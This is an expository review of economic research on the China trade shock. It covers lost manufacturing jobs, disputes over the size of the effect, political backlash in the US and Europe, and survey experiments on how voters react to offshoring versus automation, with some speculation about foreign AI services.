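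Other local employers did not make up for the lost factory jobs. Total employment fell by 0.77 points per $1,000, slightly more than factory employment did, although the extra loss outside manufacturing was too small to distinguish from zero. Unemployment accounted for about a quarter of the fall, and people who had stopped looking for work accounted for the rest. The employment rate dropped by 1.11 points among adults who had never been to college, compared with 0.42 among those who had.

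Average weekly earnings fell by about 0.8% per $1,000. Factory wages hardly changed, perhaps because the least productive workers lost their jobs first. Pay fell in shops, building firms and other local businesses, where former factory workers were now competing for jobs. The 0.8% figure probably understates the loss because it covers only people who still had work.

Few people left the areas exposed to Chinese imports, and once Autor and colleagues allowed for regional trends, they could detect no effect on the size of the working-age population. About one in ten of those who lost work went onto federal disability insurance, and most people on that programme stay until they retire or die. In exposed areas, the extra disability payments were more than thirty times as large as the extra payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the US scheme for workers who lose their jobs to imports.

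### After imports levelled off

China supplied 23.4% of American manufactured imports in 2010 and 23.6% in 2018, so the shock had stopped growing by 2010. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) used this plateau to examine whether the exposed places recovered. It measured exposure by import penetration, the growth in Chinese imports as a share of everything Americans bought from an industry. By 2007, each additional percentage point of import penetration had lowered the share of a commuting zone's working-age population employed in manufacturing by 1.45 percentage points. The loss reached 1.90 points in 2015 and was still 1.79 in 2019.

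Recovery depended heavily on education. In zones with fewer college graduates, total employment fell more than factory employment, and the working-age population did not shrink. In better-educated zones, people moved away, employers outside manufacturing grew in importance, and the effect on average income had almost vanished by 2016. North Hickory and Raleigh-Cary, both in North Carolina, were among the most exposed 5% of zones. In 2000, 43% of North Hickory's working-age population had a manufacturing job and 16% had a college degree, compared with 17% and 34% in Raleigh-Cary.

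These studies could follow places but not the people in them. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau records to track individual workers in 43 states from 2000 to 2019, and its results for workers differed from its results for places. In places with one standard deviation more exposure, a typical gap between a place and the average, manufacturing lost a net one in seven workers. But by 2013 job growth in other local industries had offset those losses, and total employment then grew faster than in less exposed places.

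The new jobs mostly went to people other than the factory workers who had lost theirs. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025), in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, describe an adjustment across generations, in which immigrants, young US-born Hispanic workers, women and college graduates filled many of the openings in shops, clinics, schools and restaurants. About two-thirds of overall job growth was in the bottom third of the earnings scale. Because the population grew faster than the number of jobs, the share of residents with work remained depressed.

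Most of the original factory workers stayed in manufacturing until they retired, but their pay grew more slowly. Some stopped working, and few found jobs in the growing local industries. The original workers became less likely to move away than similar workers elsewhere, and white men accounted for all of that change. Those who had started in the top third of earners had nearly caught up by 2019, while many in the bottom third lost work.

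Factories also shrank by not hiring. Young people who never started factory work account for 56% of the long-run decline in manufacturing employment. Companies that bought GitHub's Copilot similarly cut junior hiring but dismissed hardly anyone.

### How large was the effect?

Scott Winship collects the main criticisms in *You Autor Know* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He first assumes the 2013 estimates are correct and imagines zones with 200,000 working-age people and 20,000 factory workers. By 2007, a zone near the top of the exposure ranking would have about 2,700 fewer factory jobs (one in seven) than a zone near the bottom. A zone in the middle would have only 900 fewer (one in 22).

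He then lists studies that changed the method or the data, and several of them cut the effect by more than half:

- Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel made two statistical improvements, and the effect shrank by 55%.
- Bloom and colleagues compared 1997 with 2007, both years of the economic census, when data on workplaces are most reliable. The effect was 58% smaller.
- Jakubik and Stolzenburg counted only the value that Chinese imports added, since a phone from a Chinese factory may contain American parts. By Winship's calculation, the difference in job losses between typical zones fell by 55%.
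- De Chaisemartin and Lei changed other assumptions and got imprecise results. Two of their three estimates suggested that exposure raised factory employment.

The last result would overturn the original finding, but it is too imprecise to do so alone. The others leave a smaller but still harmful loss. Cutting the estimated effect by 55% would reduce Oakdale's gap with Rivermouth from about 1,500 factory jobs to about 700, or 7% of Oakdale's factory workforce. These studies mostly made their corrections one at a time, and Winship expects that combining them would shrink the effect further. He also sees little justification for the later papers' switch to an import-penetration measure, which by his estimate nearly triples the differences between zones.

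In 2021, Autor and colleagues examined newer statistical methods and concluded that their main findings held. They also answered critics who thought the factory jobs would have disappeared anyway, noting that the zones exposed to Chinese imports were generally not those most exposed to automation, and that no sudden burst of new technology after 2001 explained the timing. Winship, writing later, points out that manufacturing's share of the working-age population fell by 1.9% a year from 1969 to 1999 and by 2.0% a year from 1999 to 2019. A steady national trend can hide a sudden collapse in particular towns, so this does not refute Autor's findings. Winship's stronger point is that Vietnam and other low-wage countries might have sold more to Americans if China had sold less, probably hurting many of the same towns.

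The two sides have moved closer on service jobs. In 2021, Autor and colleagues disputed a finding by Bloom and colleagues that places exposed to Chinese imports gained more jobs outside manufacturing. In 2025, Autor and colleagues found such gains in individual records. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much the new jobs helped the people who had lost the old ones.

### From local gaps to a national total

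The method measures differences between places. Suppose it correctly shows that Oakdale lost 1,500 factory jobs relative to Rivermouth. Oakdale may have lost 1,500 and Rivermouth none. Or Oakdale may have lost 500 while Rivermouth gained 1,000 because cheap Chinese components let its factories expand. The estimate is the same in both cases, but the country loses 1,500 jobs in the first and gains 500 in the second.

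To get a national figure, Autor and colleagues assumed that the effect on a zone was proportional to its exposure, so a zone with no exposure would have been unaffected. They thought this reasonable because the United States was buying far more from China than it sold there. Exposure rose by $1,839 per worker between 2000 and 2007, and multiplying that by the 0.6-point effect gives a loss of about two million factory jobs. They then counted only the 48% of the rise that they attributed to Chinese supply, which reduced the estimate to 982,000. The same calculation for the 1990s gave 548,000.

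Their 2025 essay puts the loss between 2000 and 2007 at 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs, and also at about a quarter of the sector's decline. These figures are inconsistent, because a quarter of the decline is about one million jobs. Two million is the total before it is reduced to account for American demand.

A national account also has to include consumers' savings. *The “China Shock” Demystified*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, cites an estimate by Jaravel and Sager that Americans saved $411,000 for every manufacturing job lost to Chinese competition. Those savings were spread across the whole population, so each household gained little, while a laid-off worker could lose years of earnings.

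Autor and colleagues compared local income losses with the gains from cheaper imports. Jaravel and Sager's estimate implies that Chinese imports lowered consumer prices by about 1.25%. Even if every commuting zone gained that much, average real income fell in 82 of them, home to 6.3% of the population. If the national gain was about 0.2%, as some trade models estimate, average real income fell in 223 zones, home to a third of the population. These are averages, so many people in the zones that gained were also worse off. Hanson accepts that free trade raises national output, but when Brookings published *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, he said the question was how to prevent "concentrated pockets of hardship".

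### Germany and Japan

Other rich countries bought Chinese goods on a similar scale, but some lost far fewer jobs. In 2007, the eight countries that Autor, Dorn and Hanson used for comparison imported $263 billion from China and exported $197 billion to it. The United States imported $330 billion and exported $57 billion.

Germany is the clearest case of exports limiting the job losses. It imported labour-intensive goods from China and sold China cars and machine tools for its factories. Dauth and colleagues, cited by Autor and colleagues, found that job growth in German regions that specialized in exports counteracted the losses in regions that competed with imports. Switzerland also expanded its exports to China and had limited losses, while Britain, like the United States, had large ones.

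In Japan, places whose industries saw large growth in Chinese imports gained jobs, according to research that Autor and colleagues review. Many of those imports were parts that Japanese factories used in their own products, and exports were also growing. Chinese goods reduced employment at French firms when they competed with a firm's own products, but not when they were the kind of goods the firm bought as inputs.

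The effect of American exports on jobs is harder to judge. AEI's review cites Feenstra, Ma and Xu as evidence that exports to China may have offset much or all of the job loss from imports. Autor and colleagues cite the same researchers as finding that exports to China had no detectable effect on manufacturing employment, although American exports as a whole were associated with more factory jobs.

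Even in Germany, the gains and losses fell on different people. A machine-tool maker in one region could hire while a textile mill in another closed. Workers who started out in industries that competed with Chinese imports had slower earnings growth than comparable workers in other industries.

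## Did import competition turn voters towards populism and protection?

Places that faced more Chinese imports turned towards nationalist and protectionist politicians in the United States and parts of Western Europe. Vote shares usually changed by about a percentage point, enough to decide only close elections. In the United States, import competition helped the Democrats before it helped the Republicans.

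### American elections from 2000 to 2016

In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor, Dorn and colleagues compared House elections from 2002 to 2016 and presidential elections from 2000 to 2016 in places with more and less exposure to Chinese imports. They measured exposure by import penetration and isolated the effect of Chinese supply as they had in their earlier work on job losses.

Congressional districts made this harder, because they often cut across commuting zones. North Carolina's 12th district, for example, joined parts of Charlotte, Greensboro and Winston-Salem along a narrow corridor. The researchers therefore divided the mainland into 3,772 pieces, each the overlap of one county and one district. They gave each piece the exposure of its commuting zone and weighted the pieces by their share of the district's voting-age population. States redrew nearly every district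 for the 2012 election, so the researchers ignored changes between 2010 and 2012 wherever a boundary had moved.

Between 2002 and 2010, the chance of electing a Republican rose by 11.8 percentage points more in a district at the 75th percentile of import exposure than in one at the 25th. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 23 points. Turnout also rose by 2.6 points more in the more exposed district.

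Republicans won more seats in exposed districts, although their overall vote share there hardly changed and the estimate is slightly negative. They seem to have lost votes in districts they held safely and gained them in competitive ones, but none of these separate estimates is precise. For example, suppose Republicans win 70%, 48% and 30% of the vote in three districts of equal size, and 64%, 52% and 30% at a later election. Their average share falls from 49.3% to 48.7%, but they now hold two seats instead of one.

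The new winners were also further from the centre. Autor and colleagues judged each winner's ideology by who had donated to the campaign and counted the more centrist half of each party in 2002 as moderates. By 2016 the chance of electing a conservative Republican had risen 13 percentage points more in the more exposed district, mostly at the expense of moderate Democrats. In counties where non-Hispanic whites were a minority, liberal Democrats gained 21.5 points instead, and moderate Democrats again lost ground. Such areas dominate only 62 of the 432 districts, so Republicans gained more overall. The researchers caution that splitting the data this way makes chance findings more likely.

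Political donations and television news viewing followed a similar pattern. From 2002 to 2010, donations from the most liberal third of donors grew about 35% more in the more exposed district, and those from the most conservative third grew about 23% more. Donations from moderates showed no clear change. Between 2004 and 2012, the cable-news audience share of Fox News, the main conservative channel, rose about five percentage points more in exposed areas, though total cable-news viewing there did not rise.

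Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive", which seems fair. Several estimates, including the one for conservative Republicans, fall just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The results for donors, viewers and winners support one another, but they are not independent, because the researchers inferred a winner's ideology from the donors.

### Could fewer imports have changed the 2016 result?

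Presidential elections are easier to compare because voters everywhere choose between the same candidates. From 2000 to 2016, an extra percentage point of import penetration raised the Republican share of the two-party vote by about 1.7 points. That amounts to a difference of about one point between a county at the 75th percentile of exposure and one at the 25th.

In the companion paper *A Note on the Effect of Rising Trade Exposure*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2016) estimated how the closest states would have voted in 2016 if Chinese imports had grown more slowly. For each county, they multiplied the effect per point, 1.67, by the county's growth in import penetration and by the size of the imagined cut in that growth. This gives the share of voters who would have chosen Hillary Clinton instead of Donald Trump. Each of these voters changes the margin by two votes.

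| | Actual result | Import growth 10% smaller | 25% smaller | 50% smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's lead in Michigan | 13,107 | −3,979 | −29,608 | −72,324 |
| Trump's lead in Wisconsin | 24,081 | 11,067 | −8,455 | −40,991 |
| Trump's lead in Pennsylvania | 73,224 | 52,630 | 21,739 | −29,746 |
| Trump's electoral votes (270 to win) | 306 | 290 | 280 | 260 |

If import growth had been half as large, Clinton would have won all three states and the presidency. Winning Michigan would have required about 43,000 people to vote differently, fewer than one voter in a hundred.

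The researchers call their own exercise "extremely restrictive" because it assumes that everything else about the election would have stayed the same. Without the China shock, Republicans might have nominated someone other than Trump. The outcome also depends on Pennsylvania, which would have stayed Republican if the true effect were below about 1.2 points instead of 1.67, and that is well within the margin of error. The calculation also assumes that places with no import exposure did not react, the same assumption that Autor and colleagues needed to turn local job losses into a national total. Many other things could also have changed the result in a state decided by 0.3%.

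### Why Democrats gained first

Until 2000, Congress could decide each year to end the low American tariffs on Chinese goods, which would have raised the average rate from 4% to 34%. Congress then made the low rates permanent, so companies could invest in Chinese production without fearing a sudden increase. The change most affected the industries whose tariffs could have risen the most.

*Did Trade Liberalization with China Influence US Elections?* (Che, Lu and colleagues, 2015), later extended to the 2016 election, uses that gap between the two tariff rates to measure each county's exposure. It examines how voting in more and less exposed counties diverged after 2000, compared with the 1990s. In the following decade, a county at the 75th percentile of exposure gave House Democrats 2.2 points more of the vote, relative to one at the 25th. The effect was weaker in Senate elections, and it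 had disappeared by 2016.

This conflicts less with the Republican gains than it first appears to. Che and colleagues start in 1992 and find that the Democratic advantage peaked in 2008, while Autor and colleagues start their House analysis in 2002 and find Republican seat gains only from 2010. But Autor and colleagues also found that exposure raised both turnout and the Republican presidential vote, while Che and colleagues found no significant effect on either.

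To explain the early shift, Che and colleagues compared representatives who won by very small margins. A district that narrowly elects a Democrat is much like one that narrowly elects a Republican, so if the two representatives vote differently in Congress, the likely reason is their party. In the early 2000s, Democrats were significantly more likely to vote to restrict trade, partly because they opposed George W. Bush, a Republican president who favoured freer trade.

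The parties' positions then changed. The Tea Party, a conservative Republican movement hostile to trade agreements, became prominent around 2010 and grew more popular in exposed areas. From 2012 to 2016, Republicans in Congress were at least as opposed to trade as Democrats, although the estimates for those years are imprecise. In the 2016 campaign, Trump called for a 45% tariff on Chinese goods, and Clinton came out against a large new trade agreement with Pacific countries. Che and colleagues conclude that voters in exposed areas moved towards whichever party was more likely to restrict trade.

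### Nationalist parties in Europe

In a column republished by Naked Capitalism (2017), Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig reported a similar movement to the right in Western Europe. They estimated that radical-right parties would win 0.7 percentage points more of the vote in a region at the 75th percentile of import exposure than in one at the 25th. That difference is small in absolute terms but sizeable for parties that averaged only 5% of the vote.

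Another study by Colantone and Stanig, which Autor and colleagues cite, found that British regions more exposed to Chinese trade also voted more strongly to leave the European Union in 2016, although the referendum was not about trade with China.

In Germany, imports from low-wage countries raised support for nationalist parties between 1987 and 2009, while growing exports lowered it, according to *The Effect of Trade on Workers and Voters* (Dippel, Gold and colleagues). Low-skilled factory workers reacted most. An early version, *Globalization and Its (Dis-)Content* (Dippel, Gold and Heblich), found that only support for the extreme right shifted significantly, and that changes in the local labour market accounted for about two-thirds of the effect. The remaining third could reflect fear of future losses or resentment among people who still had jobs.

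Both trade and automation eliminated factory jobs. Bekhtiar (2025) estimates that the decline of manufacturing explains about a third of the rise in the Austrian far right's vote between 1995 and 2019, and that trade and automation contributed about equally. If they account for the whole decline, trade explains roughly a sixth of the far right's rise. A foreign AI service that replaces an office worker is both an import and a form of automation.

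### Politicians who supply the grievance

Colantone, Ottaviano and Stanig (2021), in *The Backlash of Globalization*, argue that people often cannot tell whether trade, technology or something else has hurt them, and that even economists struggle to separate the causes. Populist parties, which claim to speak for ordinary people against a self-serving elite, can attract people with many different losses by promising protection in general, without identifying the cause.

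Autor and colleagues review three theories of how this happens. In the first, people in a shrinking local economy compete for public money and support whoever promises to put their own group first. In the second, hardship makes people identify more strongly with their nation or ethnic group and start to want tariffs and tougher immigration policies. In the third, politicians deliberately stir up divisive issues because anger brings their core supporters to the polls. Autor and colleagues suspect that the last two reinforce each other, but they cannot tell the theories apart with their data.

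The timing suggests that politicians played an important role. Chinese imports surged after 2001, but exposed American districts did not start replacing Democrats with Republicans until the Tea Party offered them a new kind of Republican in 2010. In Germany, trade exposure used to benefit small far-right parties such as the NPD. The policy site BST Europe reports that researchers could no longer detect this effect on the older parties after Alternative for Germany (AfD) emerged in 2013, and concludes that the AfD had captured their frustrated voters. Dippel and colleagues also found that trade exposure increased support for the AfD. The discontent existed before the AfD, but the party's greater success gave it far more weight in parliament.

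Mainstream politicians can also defuse the discontent by voting for protection. Feigenbaum and Hall (2015), in *How legislators respond to localized economic shocks*, studied US House votes from 1990 to 2010. Representatives from districts that faced more Chinese competition voted for more protection on trade bills but did not change their other votes. They were no more likely than others to lose their seats or face a challenger from their own party. The shift towards protection was strongest among those most at risk of defeat, which suggests that they protected their seats by giving voters what they wanted on trade.

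### From votes to trade policy

Congress approved new trade agreements in the 2000s despite these protectionist votes in the House. Representatives from exposed districts were a minority, and the leaders of both parties supported the agreements. Che and colleagues cite research by Bombardini, Li and Trebbi, who found that legislators knew a lot about the coming China shock but gave little weight to the harm it would do.

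Over a longer period and across more countries, politics did move towards protection. Colantone and colleagues studied 23 rich democracies from 1980 to 2019, using counts of statements in party manifestos. They gave each party a score:

score = log(0.5 + protectionist or isolationist statements) − log(0.5 + statements in favour of openness)

A manifesto with 12 statements against openness and four in favour scores about +1. If those counts are swapped, it scores about −1. The 0.5 keeps the score defined when a manifesto has no statements on one side. The statements cover tariffs, but also national sovereignty, international organizations and the European Union. Colantone and colleagues then averaged the parties' scores in each election, weighting each party by its vote share.

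The average position moved towards openness until the early 1990s and towards isolation from the mid-1990s. Parliaments and governments shifted too, and trade policy became more protectionist, especially after the 2008 financial crisis. Australia and New Zealand were exceptions, perhaps because they sold raw materials to a growing China.

The score can rise even if no voter switches party. Suppose an open-trade party with a score of −2 wins 50% of the vote, a moderate party at −1 wins 40% and a nationalist party at +2 wins 10%. The average is −1.2. If ten percentage points of the vote move from the open-trade party to the nationalists, the average rises to −0.8. It also rises to −0.8 if no voter switches but the open-trade party changes its manifesto enough to score −1.2. Colantone and colleagues therefore measured what parties offered as well as what voters wanted.

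Opinion surveys suggest the parties moved further than the public. In recent years 39% of Americans and 60% of Italians said they did not personally benefit from trade, but Colantone and colleagues found no downward trend in the share of people who think trade is good for their country. They attribute part of the backlash to trade and the rest to automation, immigration, cultural worries and spending cuts after the financial crisis. The shift began in the mid-1990s, when China was still a fairly small supplier, so Chinese imports cannot have started it.

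The largest change in American policy came in 2018, when Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods and on steel and aluminium from nearly every country. By then, China's share of American manufactured imports had been flat for eight years, so worry about imports probably made the tariffs easier to introduce but did not trigger them. Voters and legislators in exposed places already favoured protection, but the change required a president willing to use the tariff powers Congress had given him. The tariffs may not have won votes. Che and colleagues cite a study by Blanchard, Bown and Chor which found that Republicans lost support in trade-exposed areas in the 2018 congressional elections.

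Security then became a stronger motive for protection. Joe Biden kept most of Trump's tariffs, the pandemic made people worry about shortages of foreign supplies, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed the danger of depending on a hostile country for energy. That October the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking technology to China. The restrictions were meant to slow China's technological progress and did nothing for American factory workers who competed with Chinese goods. Not every country turned towards protection. A large Asian trade agreement took effect in January 2022, and African governments were building a free-trade area.

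### When service exports keep governments popular

Most of this research concerns factory jobs and imported goods. In *Winners and Losers in International Trade*, Jensen, Quinn and Weymouth (2016) also looked at services, which the United States exports more than it imports. They asked whether voters who benefit from trade reward the president's party.

They first compared the 16 presidential elections from 1952 to 2012. The president's party won about six points more of the vote when exports rose by 1% of GDP, and about four points less when imports rose by as much. Sixteen elections is a small sample, and trade in goods accounted for most of the result.

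Jensen and colleagues then followed 3,105 counties through the six elections from 1992 to 2012, using confidential census records on individual workplaces. They classed a service as tradable, meaning it can be sold at a distance, if its jobs were about as geographically concentrated as those of most manufacturing industries. Barbers work wherever people live, but software publishers and investment banks cluster in a few places and serve customers elsewhere. The researchers also divided workplaces by whether average pay was above or below the national median household income.

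One standard deviation more jobs in well-paid tradable services raised the vote share of the president's party in a county by about 1.3 points. The same increase in low-paid tradable manufacturing lowered it by 1.3 points, while in low-paid tradable services it raised the share by 1.5 points, which the researchers had not clearly predicted. Low-paid tradable services include credit-card companies, but also limousine firms and theme parks, whose workers may never think about foreign trade. The measure covers services that could be exported, whether or not they are, so some of the gain may come from growing industries with mostly American customers.

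If the well-paid jobs disappeared, the same estimate would imply a loss of about 1.3 points for the party in power. The true loss could be larger, because people may react more strongly to losing a good job than to a neighbour getting one. The estimates combine counties that gained such jobs with counties that lost them, so they cannot show whether losses have a larger effect than gains.

The loss would matter more in some places than in others. In the ten swing states, where either party could win, the electoral damage from low-paid manufacturing jobs was about twice the national estimate, but well-paid service jobs had no clear effect. Presidents therefore have more reason to protect a carpet mill in North Carolina than a software company in a state that always votes the same way. If AI hurt mainly service workers in safe states or districts, politicians might be slower to respond.

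The effect on governments' popularity extends beyond the United States. Aksoy, Guriev and Treisman (2024), in *Globalization, Government Popularity, and the Great Skill Divide*, used polls of a million people in 121 countries from 2005 to 2018. Skilled people's confidence in the government, relative to that of unskilled people, rose when a country exported more products that need highly skilled labour and fell when it imported more of them. An earlier version of the paper counted services as well as goods and found no such effects among the unskilled.

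AI could hurt a government's popularity through both routes. A country that loses foreign programming contracts has fewer skill-intensive exports, and one that buys a foreign AI service to do its own programming has more skill-intensive imports. The results imply that in either case skilled workers would lose confidence in their government. This is an inference from ordinary trade, and it may fit software engineers in Bengaluru better than call-centre agents in Manila, whose work may count as less skilled. It also does not establish whether these workers would turn against foreigners or simply vote for the opposition.

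### Did compensation soften the reaction?

Governments can try to prevent a backlash by helping the people who lose out. In the United States, Trade Adjustment Assistance supports workers who lose their jobs to imports. Jensen and colleagues found that the president's party did worse in counties where more workers applied for it, confirming a 2011 study by Yotam Margalit. But applications mainly reflect where jobs disappeared, so this does not mean that the aid failed.

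Margalit came closer to testing this, finding that in 2004 George W. Bush lost fewer votes over trade-related job losses in places where the government had approved more of the affected workers for training and income support. Places with more approvals may differ in other ways, such as having stronger unions that help workers apply, but this is some evidence that compensation works.

The European evidence is less direct. Colantone and colleagues report that left-wing parties opposed to globalization gained most where spending cuts after the financial crisis were deepest, which suggests that withdrawing support makes people angrier. Yet Germany and Austria have much larger welfare states than the United States, and their far-right parties still gained in places hurt by trade, though the gains might have been larger without the benefits.

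Import competition also reduces local tax revenue, according to research cited by Autor and colleagues and by Che and colleagues, so towns have less to spend just when more people need help. The money for that help has to come from the national government. Jeffry Frieden, a political scientist whom Che and colleagues cite, blames the discontent on governments that failed to compensate people who lost out and on parties that ignored them.

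Gennaioli and Tabellini, whose theory Autor and colleagues review, are less optimistic about benefits. In their model, hardship can lead people to identify less with their class and more with their nation. Those who lose from trade then want more protection from foreign competition and less redistribution, so a government that offered larger benefits would be giving many of them something they no longer ask for.

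## Whom do people blame when foreign technology takes the job?

AI bought from abroad is both an import and a form of automation, and voters and politicians have reacted very differently to the two. In *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) count 29 tweets by Donald Trump up to April 2020 that mention automation, robots or technology, and at least 528 that mention trade or tariffs. Yet they think automation has eliminated at least as many factory jobs as trade has.

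People may react to foreign AI as they did to Chinese goods if they see it as an import, but much less strongly if they see it as a machine. Election results are a poor guide to this difference because robots and imports tended to hit the same manufacturing towns. Researchers have therefore turned to survey experiments, which show randomly chosen groups different versions of a story and compare their answers. Because the groups differ only by chance, a large gap almost certainly comes from the story.

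### Offshoring provokes more anger than technology

For *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection* (2020), Di Tella and Rodrik wrote a news article about a garment plant in "Creekstown" with 900 jobs at risk. In mid-2018 they showed it to Americans on an online marketplace for small tasks and kept 5,685 responses. Six groups each read a different cause for the closure, while a control group read about the plant's plans with no mention of job losses. Everyone then chose one response for the federal government: do nothing, give financial help to workers who lose their jobs, or restrict garment imports.

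| Cause in the article | Share who chose to restrict imports |
|---|---|
| No job losses (control group) | 9% |
| Bad management | 10% |
| New technology | 14% |
| Falling demand | 15% |
| Production moves to France | 23% |
| Production moves to Cambodia | 29% |
| Production moves to Cambodia, with a line about labour abuses | 29% |

The workers' loss was the same in every story, but the Cambodia version made people twice as likely to want import limits as the technology version. The French and first Cambodian versions differed only in the name of the country, yet support for import limits differed by six percentage points. Financial help was the most popular choice overall, at 70% in the control group. The trade stories made people less likely to choose it, and only the story about bad management clearly made them more likely to. Di Tella and Rodrik suspect that people do not want import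 limits to reward managers who ruined their own plant.

Trump supporters reacted more strongly than Clinton supporters. Among Trump supporters, the share who wanted import limits rose from 17% in the control group to 56% after the first Cambodia story. Among Clinton supporters, it rose from 7% to 16%. After the technology story, the share rose to 25% among Trump supporters and hardly changed among Clinton supporters.

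The trade stories raised demand for import limits by about 20 points among people without a postgraduate degree and by only eight among those with one. AI threatens many well-educated workers, so the reaction to it might be milder, though highly educated people have mostly gained from trade until now and may feel differently once their own jobs are at risk.

Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc (2025), in *The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes*, ran a similar test on 3,505 Americans in the winter of 2021–22, before ChatGPT was released. They asked people to imagine that a local company was laying off 1,000 employees because it was moving production abroad, because new technology was replacing workers, or because it was going bankrupt. People rated, from 0 to 10, how far they agreed that political leaders should prevent such layoffs. Compared with bankruptcy, offshoring raised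 the average rating by 1.42 and automation by 0.85. Baccini and colleagues report these effects as 14 and nine percentage points, meaning percentages of the ten-point scale, not of people who changed their minds.

The respondents also rated how good different kinds of politician would be at preventing the layoffs. Three descriptions were meant to capture authoritarian traits: a politician who does not feel constrained by the rules, one who accepts that change sometimes requires force, and one who helps local people even if it upsets the rest of the country. The offshoring story raised the average rating of these three by 0.23 points, while the automation story had no detectable effect. Neither story increased the appeal of political outsiders or of politicians who listen to the people.

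The authoritarian effect is small, with average ratings of 5.01 after bankruptcy, 5.06 after automation and 5.23 after offshoring. The third description would also fit many ordinary members of Congress who fight for their districts.

Baccini and colleagues suggest that offshoring may stand out because it benefits an identifiable group of outsiders, foreign workers. Foreign AI only partly fits this description, since a foreign company gets some of the money but no foreign worker gets the job. Neither experiment tests whether a foreign company's gain is enough to provoke people, because in both the foreign threat is always a worker and the technology has no nationality.

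### The economic-nationalism model

Chaudoin and Mangini separated the two, starting with a theory of why nationality should matter. In their model, offshoring or automation makes a country richer overall but leaves some people poorer. The government can either restrict the change, with a tariff or limits on automation, or allow it and tax the winners to compensate the losers.

winners' income = I + αA(p) − t

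losers' income = I + (1 − α)A(p) + ℓ(t)

I is each group's income before the change. A(p) is the country's total gain, which shrinks as the restriction p gets stricter. The number α is greater than 1 and measures how unevenly the change affects the two groups. The government takes t from the winners, and a smaller amount, ℓ(t), reaches the losers, because some money is lost in collecting taxes and paying benefits.

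Chaudoin and Mangini illustrate the model with a numerical example. Each group starts with an income of 10, the total gain is 10 − p², α is 1.25, and ℓ(t) is the natural logarithm of t + 1. If the government does nothing, the winners end up with 22.5 and the losers with 7.5. A restriction of strength 1 cuts the total gain from 10 to 9, which leaves the winners with 21.25 and the losers with 7.75. The losers gain 0.25 from the restriction, and the winners lose 1.25. The government could instead have given the losers the same 0.25 by taking only 0.28 from the winners.

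Voters who care only about incomes would therefore start with compensation. They would add restrictions only once giving the losers one more unit of income through compensation cost the winners more than five units.

In this model, an economic nationalist also wants the country to be self-sufficient, so she likes exports and dislikes imports. She will accept the cost of a tariff because it makes the country more self-sufficient, which compensation cannot do. Because the tariff already protects some of the losers, she wants less compensation for them.

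When a voter's own country makes the machines, her preferences on automation are the reverse of her preferences on imports. She prefers light restrictions and more help for the unemployed, because limits on robots would hurt an export industry. Chaudoin and Mangini think this explains why American populists campaign against imports but not robots. The populists' supporters agree about foreign goods but have mixed feelings about stopping American technology.

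When foreigners make the machines, a nationalist has no domestic industry to protect, so we would expect her to want restrictions. A German voter who worries about Claude or ChatGPT has much less to lose from restricting them than an American voter, whose country has built a successful industry around them, at least in national pride and exports.

### American robots and foreign robots

Chaudoin and Mangini tested these predictions in September and October 2020. They recruited about 6,400 Americans and kept the 3,154 who consented and passed attention checks. Everyone read an article, which the researchers had written, about layoffs at a General Motors plant in Michigan. It gave one of four causes:

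- The company was moving jobs to another country.
- The company was moving jobs to another American state.
- American firms had developed software and robots that replaced the workers. The article showed the headquarters of Cisco, an American technology company.
- Firms in Europe and Asia had developed the software and robots. The article showed the headquarters of the Chinese company Alibaba.

Respondents then used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate three policies: higher unemployment benefits, higher tariffs on imported cars, and stricter rules on replacing workers with automation. Chaudoin and Mangini added up the three ratings to measure the total demand for action and calculated each policy's share of that total. *The Journal of Politics* published a later version of the study in 2024. The 2021 working paper gives these estimates for the October respondents:

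| Cause of the layoffs | Total (out of 300) | Share for limits on automation | Share for tariffs | Share for benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs move to another state | 182 | 29.4% | 32.8% | 37.7% |
| Jobs move abroad | 192 | 29.8% | 33.8% | 36.4% |
| American automation | 180 | 28.2% | 32.3% | 39.5% |
| Foreign automation | 182 | 30.5% | 32.0% | 37.4% |

Only moving jobs abroad clearly raised overall demand for action, by nearly ten points compared with moving them to another state. Demand was almost the same for foreign and American automation, and the two-point gap is well within the margin of error.

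Respondents did want a different kind of action when the technology was foreign. The share of their total support going to limits on automation rose 2.3 percentage points, and the share going to unemployment benefits fell 2.1. On the original 100-point sliders, that is roughly four or five points more support for limits and about three points less for benefits. Both shifts are in the direction the model predicts and are unlikely to be due to chance. But strong Democrats and strong Republicans differed by almost 13 points in the share they gave to benefits, about six times the effect of the technology being foreign.

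The true effect could be larger. At the end of the survey, only 63% of respondents correctly identified the cause of the layoffs in their article, and those who missed it could hardly have reacted to it. The questionnaire also offered no policy aimed only at foreign technology. Its tariffs applied to cars, and its automation rules would have restricted American software as much as Chinese. A German voter thinking about American AI might want a tax or a ban that spares German companies.

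The evidence for tariffs is weaker than the model implies. Tariffs received a slightly larger share when jobs moved abroad than when they moved to another state, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The shift towards limits on automation may not come from a wish for self-sufficiency. The article showed a Chinese company in the year the pandemic began, so some readers may have been reacting to their distrust of China, and a story about Swiss software might not have had the same effect.

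### Misplaced blame

Workers may also be angry at foreigners because they misidentify why they lost their jobs. A factory's move abroad is easy to notice, whereas machines can take over tasks gradually. People who lose work to software might therefore blame trade or immigration, especially if politicians encourage them to. *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research linking concern about automation to negative feelings about immigrants.

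Confusion cannot be the whole explanation. The article that Di Tella and Rodrik showed respondents said explicitly that new technology had put the plant at risk, and the share who wanted to restrict imports still rose by five points. Part of the increase may be an artefact of the questionnaire. It had no option to restrict technology, so respondents who wanted to protect the jobs, and not just compensate the workers, could only choose import restrictions.

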